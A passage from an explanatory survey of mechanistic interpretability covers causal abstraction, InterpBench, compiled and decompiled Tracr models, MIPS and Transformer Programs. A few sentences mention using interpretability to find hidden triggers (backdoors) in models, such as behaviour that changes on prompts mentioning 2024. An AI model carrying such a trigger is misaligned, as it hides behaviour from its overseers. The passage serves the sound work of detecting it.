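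2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one if we ignore rounding. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from runs on real inputs, as in interchange interventions.

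XOR gives a rough idea of why the theorem is true. Suppose some layer of a network has a different activation pattern for each of the four inputs. Since the pattern identifies the input, a flexible map can compute `a AND b` itself and put the result in one coordinate, with everything else about the input in the others. If we copy that coordinate from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,1), the coordinates represent an input of (0,1) with `a AND b` equal to 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. The map can therefore translate this combination back into any unused activation pattern, including one that makes the network output 0. The swap then has exactly the effect that the program with `m1` and `m2` predicts, but only because the map computed the variable and was chosen to produce that output. The same method would work for `n2`, or for a variable in some much stranger program.

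Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. Their language task was to complete sentences with the right name. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, for example, the right name for the recipient is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names occur. A flexible map, implemented as a small neural network, reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. It also scored high on the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

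Some earlier findings also depended on the type of map. With rotations, the variables for a task about matching pairs became much harder to find in the third layer of a small network. Researchers could have inferred from this where the network uses them. With the flexible map, the difference between layers disappeared.

The flexible map failed to match one algorithm, whose only internal variable was a copy of the first of four inputs. IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map wasn't powerful enough, since further experiments suggested that the network does retain this input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it.

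### Limiting the maps

The most direct remedy is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 account allows for this restriction by defining implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. Their example uses two small circuits that take two pairs of bits and determine whether the bits match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit checks each pair separately and compares the results. The other has a variable for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer, but none for the second pair. The missing variable can be calculated from the other two. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A reversible map therefore turns one circuit into the other, although setting a single variable in the first can require changing how the second computes its answer. Anyone who accepts all reversible maps has to accept that the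 second circuit also checks both pairs separately.

Limiting the maps to rotations largely prevents them from doing the computation in place of the network. In the experiments with names, Sutter and colleagues found that rotations matched the algorithm almost perfectly only once the largest model was fully trained, and that the rotations' score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. A rotation can also fit a program when no grouping of neurons does. This happened in a network that had learned the matching task, for the program that checks each pair separately.

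The restriction would be a mistake if networks store some variables in a way that no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence in onion-like layers, where a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position. As of 2025, they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model uses in such a non-linear way, but researchers who search only with rotations are unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore call the choice a dilemma, because simple maps may miss variables, while powerful maps may make it seem that the network uses variables it doesn't.

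Testing a map on new kinds of input partly solves this problem. When the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared while the map was being trained, the flexible map's score dropped sharply, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable. This check doesn't require deciding in advance how networks store information. But it doesn't catch every bad map, because some flexible maps in the other experiments worked on unseen inputs.

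Neither remedy makes the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons, without rotating the activations first, and still found thousands of perfect mappings.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Preferring simpler explanations would eliminate some of these, such as the two XOR formulas with a redundant step and circuits with unnecessary connections. Méloux and colleagues doubt that it can narrow the choice much further. In their experiments, several explanations were often equally simple, and they question whether one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different account of how a network works. Simpler maps usually fit less well, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

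Simplicity is more useful when a network makes mistakes. Suppose a network behaves like the program for matching pairs, except that it treats one particular pair of different symbols as identical. A program that includes this exception would have a higher IIA than the simpler one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler program may still be the better explanation, because it lets us say that the network misjudged the pair, while the program with the exception counts the misjudgement as correct. They also think simpler programs may predict better in general. If so, the best explanation doesn't always have the highest IIA.

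Méloux and colleagues also propose a stricter test, causal abstraction in its full form. IIA examines the neurons that an explanation mentions and mostly ignores the rest. Under full causal abstraction, an explanation must account for all the network's states and include a reason for anything it leaves out. The stricter test could expose an explanation that describes one of several redundant pathways as if it were the only one.

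### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers don't mind having several explanations. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation is good if it lets people predict or change a network's behaviour, so two explanations that do this equally well are equally good. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but predict the same motions.

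This view has helped clarify one dispute. Critics of distributed alignment search showed that a swap can change a network's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent how the network ordinarily works. Its defenders replied that the explanation still allowed them to predict and control the network. Both can be right, since they wanted different things from an explanation. *Position* (2026) recommends that papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that a swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

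The pragmatic standard is probably enough for steering a model on familiar inputs. It is less satisfactory for learning how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried, which is the main reason to extract algorithms. Two explanations may predict equally well on every test so far but differ on a prompt that mentions 2024. Someone worried about hidden triggers therefore needs to know which explanations remain and where their predictions differ. Testing those inputs can then eliminate some of the explanations, as the swap from (0,0) into (1,1) does for the two XOR programs.

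### Comparing algorithms without naming them

A researcher may also want to know whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, studying the small one is enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, from March 2026, defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares the sets of networks that fit each interpretation rather than the descriptions, which may differ only in wording.

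In practice, the method works with a sample from each set. It makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. It then compares the activations of different models by how well a linear transformation turns one into the other. For each model, the method checks whether one of its own variants is closer to it than the other model is. If both models use the same algorithm, the variant should win only about half the time. If they use different ones, it should win almost always. With $s$ wins in $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score is

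$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

which is 1 when the variants win half the comparisons and 0 when they win all of them.

The developers tested this score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate. Pairs made from the same program got high scores. Pairs made from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs made from a sorting program and a counting program scored 0.01. The score therefore reflected the greater similarity between two sorting methods than between sorting and counting, without requiring a description of the methods.

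On the task of completing sentences with the right name, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other, Pythia models scored 0.92, and comparisons between the two families scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appear to use the same algorithm despite their difference in size.

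This reply deals more directly than the others with the problem that one algorithm can have many descriptions and many locations. But a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, which someone still has to work out for at least one of the models. The method also relies on linear comparisons, so it makes an assumption similar to the one behind rotations. And creating variants of a trained model requires knowing which components don't matter, which is difficult to establish when a network has thousands of equally good circuits.

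## What can compiled models teach about tools for reading trained ones?

When a tool finds a circuit in a trained model, researchers have no known correct circuit to check it against, and thousands of other circuits may pass the same tests. A compiled model provides that check because its designer knows which heads and MLPs run the program and what each computes. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr with this use in mind. They proposed using compiled models as test cases, and eventually benchmarks, for interpretability methods.

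The usual alternative is to score a tool against a circuit that people have found by hand. A popular choice is the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete a sentence with the right name. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested this circuit by swapping activations between runs, one component at a time. Some components outside the circuit affected the model's answer more often than some components inside it. Swapping the activations of the first layer's MLP, which the circuit's discoverers hadn't studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. Scoring against this circuit would therefore penalize a tool for including that MLP, which is probably a correct finding.

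### Marking a tool

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) is a typical tool of this kind. It starts at a network's output and works back towards the input. It intervenes on each connection to measure the effect on the output, and removes the connection if that effect is below a threshold. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

Suppose a compiled model has seven connections, three of which belong to the program. A tool scores these three 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the other four 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds two of the three true connections and no false ones. With a threshold of 0.15, it finds all three true connections and one of the four false ones.

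To avoid depending on one threshold, Gupta and colleagues plot the share of true connections a tool finds against the share of false ones it wrongly includes, at many thresholds. They grade the tool by the area under this curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. In the example, the true connection scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is 0.92. A perfect tool gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

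The score measures only whether the tool found the right components. One program in the benchmark cubes every number in a list, and another takes the sine of every number. Each needs only one MLP, but the lookup tables inside differ. A tool could therefore get a perfect score on both without showing that they compute different things.

### Known circuits in learned weights

Tracr's models are too easy a test for interpretability tools because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own axis. Lindner and colleagues' compression helps only a little, because the compressed models still contain the components that were entirely zero before compression.

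Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to follow the compiled ones. They gave each network up to four attention heads per layer, although Tracr usually needs one or two. They then matched each head in the compiled model to a random head in the same layer of the new network, which left some of the new network's heads with no counterpart in the program.

Their training method extends an earlier one that uses interchange interventions, the swaps between runs described in the previous section. Training makes the same swap in the compiled model and in the new network, and penalises any difference between their outputs. In the earlier notation, for a component $k$ of the program, a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, this penalty is

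$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(P_{k \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{k \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

This isn't enough, because it never touches the leftover components. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network has one node assigned to $3x$ and two leftover nodes that hold $x$ and $-x$. The network adds all three nodes and then adds 2. The leftover nodes cancel, so every answer is right. Swapping the assigned node also gives the right result. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, the output changes from 5 to 14, as it would in the program. But swapping the node that holds $x$ changes the output from 5 to 8, although this node should have no effect.

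Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness penalty. If $u$ is a leftover component and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{u \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

so the network learns not to let leftover components affect its answers. A third penalty covers ordinary mistakes, without any swaps. Without the strictness penalty, several leftover components had a large effect on the output. With it, they had almost none.

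InterpBench, the resulting benchmark, contains 86 networks. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 networks, and another 59 programs come from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with language models in 2024. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for names. The programs perform tasks such as adding 1 to every number, reversing a sequence and removing repeated tokens. Gupta and colleagues trained the first 16 program-based networks until they passed every swap in a validation set, and used these 16 to compare tools.

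The new networks look more like trained ones. For `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of x's so far, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix of each model with that in an ordinarily trained network. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, Tracr's model scored 6.87 and the new network 0.16. The new networks' circuits were also harder to recover with ACDC than those in Tracr's models.

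InterpBench ranked the tools more clearly than earlier work had. Subnetwork probing, which trains a mask that switches components on or off, had seemed about as good as ACDC in tests that relied mostly on circuits found by hand. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Against edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates every connection's effect from gradients, the figure was 91%. A refinement of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points did much better. Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this refinement and ACDC and concluded that it is just as good, but 16 networks are too few to support that conclusion.

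The ranking may also partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Small gradients would put tools that rely on gradients at a disadvantage they might not have on ordinary networks.

The answer key is also open to doubt. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit in the `frac_prevs` network with their average values. None of the network's outputs were then within 0.05 of the right answer, and 84% were within 0.25, which is a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. This test may be unfair, because changing so many components at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches. But setting single components outside the circuit to zero also had sizeable effects in some networks, so Gupta and colleagues acknowledged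 that their circuits might not be entirely correct.

In the first 16 networks, each strictness swap altered only one leftover component, so two of them could still act as backups for each other. Training for the other 69 program-based networks swapped a random selection of leftover components at once, half of them on average, which should help prevent this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tested its score for comparing algorithms on 600 transformers it made with Gupta and colleagues' technique.

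These networks are all small, and each runs a single program. They have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating overlapping features. The researchers regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, reasoning that a tool that can't find a circuit in these networks won't find one in a large language model. That is mostly reasonable, though a tool that depends on gradients might fail on these networks for reasons that don't apply to larger models.

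### Compiling part of a network

Tracr and InterpBench both need a program for the network's whole computation. For most tasks that people train networks on, nobody can write the whole program, but someone may be able to write part of it. Cajal is a programming language designed for this case. Its programs can contain free variables, which the program uses but doesn't define. In `if x then y else z`, the variables `x`, `y` and `z` are all free. The compiler turns the `if` into weights, and trained parts of the network supply the variables' values.

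Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, describe the basic method, for networks simpler than transformers. They represent "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). If $x$ is the vector $(x_1, x_2)$, the conditional compiles to

$$x_1\, y + x_2\, z.$$

This gives $y$ when $x$ is exactly true, $z$ when $x$ is exactly false, and a mixture of the two in between. The mixture is essential for training because if the network picked one branch, a small change in $x$ would usually leave the output unchanged, and gradient descent would provide no signal for improving the part that supplies $x$.

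One of their experiments used pairs of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether both were even or both odd, and the compiled program was:

```
if x then (if y then true else false)
     else (if y then false else true)
```

Two ordinary networks, one for each image, supplied `x` and `y`. If they output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the program's value for "true" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The networks were trained using only the final answers, without labels for `x` or `y`. The combined network learned faster and needed less data than an ordinary one with nearly the same number of weights.

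Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved the compiler correct for programs without free variables. The compiled neurons output the vector for "true" or "false" exactly when the program evaluates to that value. The proof goes by induction on the steps of the evaluation and relies on a restriction in the language, which roughly requires a program to use each variable exactly once. This restriction makes the compiled program linear in each variable, so a mixture of two inputs produces the same mixture of their outputs.

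A second theorem covers free variables, but only if their values are vectors the compiler could have produced. It doesn't apply to a vector like (1.3, 4.7), which a trained network might supply but the compiler could not. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues argue that the practical test is whether the combined network learns its task. They rely on experiments for this because nobody can predict exactly how such networks learn.

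Another of their experiments shows how a partly compiled network can help with interpretation. The task was to return an image unchanged if it showed a 1, and otherwise to turn it into a 1. The trained network made a mistake on a 1 that looked like a 2. The researchers already knew which neurons held the condition of the `if`, which they would have had to find in an ordinary trained network. They read those neurons and found that the network had treated the image as something other than a 1. Changing the value by hand produced the right output. They then fixed the problem by penalizing errors in this condition during training.

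*Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) added loops to the Cajal language. *Compiling to transformers* (ICML 2026) extended Cajal to transformers, again with a proof that the compiler is correct. In its experiments, the developers built an attention head by compiling a program that reverses a sequence if a condition holds, then trained transformers containing that head by gradient descent. The transformers learned to use the compiled program.

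This provides a partial answer key for testing interpretability tools on a network otherwise trained by gradient descent. A tool that misses the reversal program has failed, but the key can't be used to check whether other mechanisms the tool reports elsewhere in the network are real.

The key also may not specify what the learned parts represent. The program for comparing digits gives the same answers if `x` and `y` both mean "odd" instead of "even", so training can produce either meaning. Someone who labelled `x` from the programmer's intention alone would have a 50% chance of being wrong.

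### Learning to decompile

Compiled models can also serve as training data. If a compiler can produce any number of program-weight pairs, a second network can learn to predict the program from the weights. A network that takes another network's weights as input is called a meta-model. *Inverse Tracr*, a 2023 Cambridge thesis by William Baker, investigated this approach. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes how Langosco and colleagues also investigated it, using meta-models to generate RASP code from Tracr models.

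Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, built their data from random programs. Their generator starts with a pool containing only `tokens` and `indices`. It repeatedly picks one of five RASP operations at random, fills in suitable inputs from the pool and adds the result to the pool. After a while it starts removing variables once they have been used, until one remains and becomes the output. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or quickly. This left about 533,000 programs, each 5 to 12 lines long, with their weights.

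The decompiler is a transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, but it translates weight matrices into RASP rather than sound into text. Each matrix becomes one input token, with a label for its layer and its role, such as query or MLP. Each line of the program becomes four output tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs. The decompiler picks elementwise rules from a fixed list, so it can use only rules that were in its training data.

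Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each token given the correct tokens before it. In the second, it was given only its own earlier output, as it would be in real use.

| Result | Given the correct beginning | Using its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Same input-output behaviour as the source | 41% | 73% |

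The paper's two headline results, over 30% exact reproductions and over 70% equivalent programs, come from different tests. The decompiler is given the correct earlier lines in the first test but continues from its own lines in the second, as it would in real use. The figures for real use are 26% exact and 73% equivalent. The decompiler may write working programs more often without help because many programs can be written in several ways, for instance by defining two independent variables in either order. It can stay consistent with its own earlier choices, while the correct beginning may follow a different order.

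Exact reproduction is also a harsh standard. One of the decompiler's supposed mistakes was confusing `abs(x)` with a rule that returns `x` if it is positive and 0 otherwise. But `x` was a count, which is never negative, so the two rules always give the same result. They compile to the same weights, as do `min(v, 1)` and `v * v % 3`, so a decompiler can only guess which one the original program used.

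Other features of the data make the task look easier than it is. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 5% were exact duplicates. The test programs came from the same generator as the much larger training set, so unless Thurnherr and Riesen filtered them, some had probably appeared in training. The 73% measures agreement in behaviour, not in steps.

### Inverting one compiler

The decompiler does part of what algorithm extraction requires. It turns weights into an explicit program for the whole network without needing a guess about the algorithm. Circuit discovery doesn't do this, and the tests from the previous section need somebody to propose a program first.

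But Tracr compiled every network the decompiler has been given, and a short ordinary script could probably reconstruct a program's graph from Tracr's fixed layout of variables. A meta-model is useful only if what it learns carries over to networks without that layout, and Thurnherr and Riesen report no test on trained weights.

There are good reasons to expect it to fail there. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that Tracr's weights are sparse and orderly, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes another difficulty, which applies to every meta-model. The neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ possible orders. A compiler with fixed conventions always uses the same order for a given program,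 but training could produce any of them.

A decompiler's failure on a trained network may be hard to notice, because it can only write RASP built from familiar operations and would probably still produce something that compiles. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* raises a similar worry about activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle may give a plausible but superficial explanation, which is hard to detect because the correct answer is unknown. The essay suggests testing oracles on tasks where other interpretability methods have already provided the answer.

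Thurnherr and Riesen call their work a first step and list further obstacles. Their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile, so it can't be used on large models unless that ratio falls sharply. They also don't consider its output properly readable, since a person can need several minutes to work out what even 5 to 12 lines of RASP do.

They suggest continuing the decompiler's training on compressed Tracr models to get closer to trained weights. This would add learned weights to the data, but it could also make some labels wrong, since compression apparently changed how Lindner and colleagues' sorting model stored one of its variables. A decompiler trained on wrongly labeled models would learn to describe the original program even where the compressed network does something else.

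Networks made by Gupta and colleagues' method would have more reliable labels, because the swaps in training check each component against the program. But each network took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. At one hour each, 533,000 of them would take about 61 years on one processor, or three weeks on a thousand.

Baker's thesis outlines a different approach, which is to distill an arbitrary transformer into one that a decompiler can read. Distillation trains one network to imitate another. If the new network matches only the original's outputs, the decompiled program may not describe how the original works, so researchers would still have to test the program by intervening on the original.

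Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that a meta-model could look for particular features, such as hidden triggers, instead of recovering every line of a program. This narrower goal may be more realistic, and it could be valuable for safety even though it wouldn't recover an algorithm. Langosco and colleagues have already used meta-models to detect hidden triggers in image models.

A decompiler for trained networks could be useful even if most of its proposals were wrong. Anyone can run a proposed program alongside the network and then compare the two under interventions. These checks are imperfect, but they can rule out many wrong programs without relying on the decompiler. If one proposal in twenty survived, the decompiler would still save researchers much of the work of thinking up candidates.

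## How can symbolic regression turn a trained network into code?

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler learned from half a million pairs of programs and weights, which only a compiler can supply. Symbolic regression needs only a set of inputs and outputs, and searches for a short formula that reproduces them. For example, if 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, it should return $2x + 1$. Any network can be run to produce as many inputs and outputs as needed, so in principle the method works on any network.

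Searching for one formula that covers a whole network is impractical because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and the right one would usually be very long. Researchers therefore first divide the network into pieces with only a few inputs each, which is most of the work. Where possible, they express those inputs as whole numbers or bits.

### The smallest network that learns the task

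Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. They call their method MIPS, for "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis". At step $i$, the network computes

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the new item, $y_i$ is the output and $h_i$ is a vector called the hidden state. The functions $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs. Such networks are much easier to read than transformers, because the same two functions apply at every step and everything the network remembers is in one vector. The program is always a loop, so MIPS only has to work out what goes inside it.

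MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task. Five numbers determine a network's size: the dimension of the hidden state, and the widths and depths of $f$ and $g$. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations by simplicity and works up from the simplest. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random weights. When one of them answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch correctly, MIPS searches back down for the smallest size that still works.

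The size alone is sometimes informative. The smallest network that output the number from $k$ steps earlier had $k + 1$ dimensions, one for each number it had to store. Of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, 16 needed only one dimension. Converting a row of grey pixels to black and white needed the most, at 81.

### Removing arbitrary coordinates

Even the smallest network's weights look random, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If $f$ is linear, it has the form $Wh + Vx + b$. Multiplying all hidden states by an invertible matrix $A$ turns $W$ into $AWA^{-1}$ and $V$ into $AV$, and a matching change in $g$ keeps every output the same. Training reaches one of these infinitely many versions, depending on the random starting weights.

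To find a simple version, MIPS first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes the next step more stable. It then looks for an $A$ that puts $W$ into Jordan normal form, where each variable usually depends only on itself and one neighbour. Two more steps simplify how the input enters and remove unnecessary constants. Finally, MIPS rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

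The effect is easiest to see on Sum_Last5, the task of adding up the last five numbers. Without these steps, MIPS extracts this program (slightly condensed here):

```
a = 198; b = -11; c = -3; d = 483; e = 0
for x in s:
    next_a = -b + c + 190
    next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
    next_c = b - e + 8
    next_d = -b + e - x + 472
    next_e = a + b - e - 187
    a, b, c, d, e = next_a, next_b, next_c, next_d, next_e
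    output(483 - d)
```

With them, it extracts this one:

```
a = b = c = d = e = 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
    output(a + b + c + d + e)
```

Both programs are correct. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, `d` in the first program drops from 483 to 482, stays there for five steps and then returns to 483. The program therefore outputs 1 five times and then 0, but it is hard to see why from the update lines. In the second program, each number moves from `a` to `e` and then drops out.

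The normal form suits this task particularly well. A linear memory that retains nothing after five steps has a matrix $W$ with $W^5 = 0$, and the Jordan form of $W$ is a chain in which each variable passes its value to the next. The simplification worked less well for the last six and seven numbers, where the programs Michaud and colleagues extracted look much more like the first listing.

### From points to whole numbers

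The hidden states are still vectors of real numbers, but most of the programs need discrete variables. When the inputs are bits or whole numbers, the hidden states usually form tight clusters. MIPS treats each cluster as a single state, which turns the network into a finite state machine whose transitions can be listed in a table.

For tasks with whole numbers, the clusters often lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be slanted, stretched and full of gaps. Each hidden state then has the form $h = Ak + b$, where $k$ is a list of whole numbers. MIPS finds $A$, $b$ and $k$ with what Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder.

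In one dimension, the hidden states might be 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Their distances from the first point are 1.5, 4.5 and 6. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides 6 and 4.5 by repeatedly taking remainders:

$$6 = 1 \times 4.5 + 1.5, \qquad 4.5 = 3 \times 1.5 + 0.$$

The answer is 1.5, which also divides the remaining distance. With a spacing of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2, the four states become whole numbers:

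| Hidden state | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The number 3 is missing because the data never produced it, but it would clearly be at 4.7. The offset is partly arbitrary. Using 1.7 instead would give 0, 1, 3 and 4, and reversing the direction would work too. This explains the strange constants in many extracted programs. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts every input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

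In several dimensions, MIPS compares the areas or volumes of the lattice's cells instead of distances. Real hidden states are slightly noisy, so the remainders never reach exactly zero. MIPS therefore tries many tolerances and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data.

For tasks with bits, MIPS looks for a number of clusters that is a power of two. Four clusters can represent two bits, but MIPS has to choose which cluster is 00, which is 01, and so on. It tries every assignment (24 for four clusters, 40,320 for eight) and keeps the one with the shortest program. The assignment only changes the names of the states, and the transitions between them stay the same.

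### From tables to formulas

At this point $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables. Tracr turns a programmer's rules into tables, and MIPS has to do the reverse.

For a table of bits, MIPS can always list the cases in which the result is 1 and join them with "or". If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a rule based on how many of them are 1. It then keeps the shortest formula. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it uses a program called *AI Feynman* to search formulas of up to six symbols, which can be variables, constants or any of ten operations, including multiplication, absolute value and remainder. For example, $|a| - c$ takes four symbols. The search stops at the first formula that is right for 100 data points. MIPS then inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

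For a running total modulo 3, the result is `next_a = (b + a) % 3`. This rule also covers inputs that aren't in the table, but the table isn't enough to confirm it there, since other rules would fit the table equally well. Choosing the shortest rule is a sensible way to guess the task, but it is less reliable for guessing what the network does, because the network's output has a finite number of straight pieces and can't repeat the pattern 0, 1, 2 forever as the formula does. Outside the training range, the extracted program may therefore be right where the network is wrong. This is useful if the goal is a good program, but it makes the program a less faithful description of the network.

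The formula also describes what $f$ computes without explaining how the units inside $f$ compute it. MIPS recovers the variables the network passes from one step to the next but treats each MLP as a black box.

### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The solved tasks included sums of up to seven recent numbers, recalling earlier numbers, several kinds of parity, adding binary numbers with a carry, and simulating a mass on a spring. MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, running totals modulo 4 to 8, and finding the largest number seen so far.

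Michaud and colleagues excluded every task that their networks didn't learn, and each remaining network had answered at least one test batch perfectly. The 30 failures were therefore failures to extract code from networks that had learned their tasks.

They identify two main causes, noise and continuous variables. In the network that computes the difference between the absolute values of two numbers, the hidden states almost form a lattice, but MIPS assigns a few of them the wrong whole number. A person could still guess the rule from the table, but a search that requires an exact match fails. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, use continuous variables, so no set of whole numbers describes their memory properly. The limit of six symbols may be a third cause, since computing the larger of two numbers seems to need a longer formula with the available operations.

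A correct program can also be hard to read. For the bitwise AND of two lists, MIPS found a program with two variables and a formula that joins six cases, where a programmer would write `c and d`. One variable sometimes stores information about the previous step that never affects the output. This extra variable may accurately reflect what the network does, since training doesn't penalise a network for storing useless information.

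Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024. It solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that it missed. Language models have improved enormously since then, so this comparison is now only of historical interest. Even then, Michaud and colleagues stressed that their benchmark couldn't show MIPS to be better than language models, which could already write code for much harder problems. A more lasting difference is that a language model writes a program to fit the examples, while MIPS derives one from the internal states of a network that learned the task.

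### Making a transformer readable in advance

In a transformer, many vectors interact across positions and layers, and superposition may mix the variables. Some researchers therefore constrain the architecture before training so that every trained model corresponds to a program.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this with rules borrowed largely from Tracr. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, and each head or MLP reads a fixed choice of variables and writes its result to new dimensions. Each attention head has a table that assigns one key value to every query value. Some heads copy from the nearest position with that key, or from the first token if there is none. Others add up numbers from all matching positions, so the network can count. Each MLP reads two variables and is small enough to write out as a lookup table.

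Training has to make many discrete choices, such as which variable a head reads, and gradient descent can't adjust a discrete choice gradually. Friedman and colleagues therefore let the network mix the options at first. Each option has a score, which is divided by a number called the temperature and then converted into a weight. If two variables have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a weight of 0.58 at temperature 3, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and practically 1 at temperature 0.01. (The actual method also adds random noise.) They lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, which is called annealing, and then keep only the most likely option. A fixed procedure then translates the network into an equivalent Python program.

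This worked very well on a small task, where the network was perfectly accurate on the test set. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in "a1b2b2a", and the answer is the number that followed the same letter earlier, here 1. One head copies the previous token to each position, so that every number is stored with its letter. A second head finds a number whose letter matches the final one and copies that number.

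Even here, the code for the first head lists each position separately (position 3 reads from 2, position 4 from 3, and so on) instead of using the general rule "look one position back". Position 9 reads from position 0, which does no harm because position 9 always holds a letter and nothing uses the result. Friedman and colleagues' method translates tables into code and doesn't search for formulas. A step like MIPS's regression could replace most of this list with "position minus 1".

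For the algorithmic tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP, the programs were accurate but long:

| Task | Correct tokens | Lines of code | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count tokens that are equally common | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
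| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

The bracket tasks used sequences of up to 16 tokens, and the other tasks used up to eight. The line counts include some library functions, but 713 lines is still a lot for a task for which Weiss and colleagues' program is three lines long.

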